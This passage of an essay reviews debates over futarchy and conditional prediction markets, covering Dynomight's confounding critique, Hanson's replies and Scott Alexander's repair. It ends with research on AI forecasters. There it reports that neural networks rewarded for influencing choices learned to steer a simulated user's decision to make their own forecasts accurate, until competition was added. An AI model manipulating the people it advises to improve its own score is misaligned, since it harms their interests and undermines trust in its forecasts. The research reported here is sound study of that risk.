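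The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), argued that these prices show what tends to accompany a decision, not what it causes. Suppose Tesla's chair fires Elon Musk, its chief executive. Traders might take this as a sign that she hates him and will damage the company in other ways. Their forecast of the share price after a firing could then be low even if his replacement would do a better job. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first general statement of the problem.

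Letting the market make the decision does not necessarily help. In Dynomight's example, traders bet on two coins, and the coin with the higher price is flipped. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and trades on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. If traders expect to learn which kind B is before the decision, a contract on B is worth almost $1, because they get their money back if B is the tails coin. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, with the truth about B to be revealed a day before the close, traders bid B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

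Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that the distortion arises only when information arrives between the pricing and the decision. Once everyone knew the truth about coin B, the closing prices were sound. Dynomight had already described a version without a fixed closing date, in which each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the decision happens and a 1-in-30 chance that the truth about B comes out. A fair price for B is then about 74 cents, so the market would choose B over A if the decision came first. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but B would still be priced above A even if its chance of heads were 44%.

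Hanson accepts that both examples produce biased prices but thinks organisations can avoid such situations. In the second example, they could run a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that people with inside information should trade and that the time of the decision should be clear. It also suggests that an organisation could randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This would improve estimates of what happens when a proposal is rejected, but estimates of what happens when it is accepted could still be biased.

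Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) calls confounding the "fatal flaw" of conditional markets and suggests another repair. In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election:

| | No oil | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if Democrats win | 5% | 10% |
| Growth if Republicans win | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that Republicans win | 50% | 90% |

Suppose Democrats add three points of growth with or without the oil, but oil makes a Republican victory much more likely. Today's conditional markets would then forecast 5.3% growth under Democrats and 3.9% under Republicans, a gap of only 1.4 points. Alexander proposes that traders bet today on what those markets' prices will be on the eve of the election, when everyone knows about the oil. Those bets would forecast 6.25% under Democrats and 3.25% under Republicans, which is the correct three-point gap. He concedes that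 the method fails if something traders don't know on election eve affects both the vote and the economy.

Hanson and Dynomight largely agree about when the prices mislead, but disagree about how often this happens and how easily organisations can prevent it. The Manifold article supports Hanson's view and calls the coin market artificial, because real decisions seldom come with known odds and a scheduled revelation. It also reports that traders using conditional markets beat an opponent 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, but random moves would win such a match about half the time.

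Dynomight's objection is stronger for personal advice than for a well-run company vote. A patient who reads a forecast for each treatment still chooses partly based on how ill she feels, which the forecaster may not know. Hanson's safeguards would require her to reveal everything relevant or leave the decision to the market.

### Tests on AI systems

Most of these proposals rest on proofs and small simulations. Hudson, like Armstrong and O'Rourke, trained neural networks, but only in an artificial setting with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded networks for influencing the choice. Without competition, they became very accurate about whichever action the simulated user took but less accurate about actions overall, and the user's benefit stopped rising early. With competition, both overall accuracy and the user's benefit kept improving. Networks that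 had already learned to steer the user's choice also did so much less once competition was added. Hudson says the method still needs tests in more complex settings, especially with real-world data.

Researchers have also put large language models into experimental prediction markets. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), groups of three models traded on questions such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The profits did not depend on the models' forecasts, so that market could not test whether a language model would steer a decision to improve its score. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) studied markets that tie up traders' money for a long time, giving $10,000 each to ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2.
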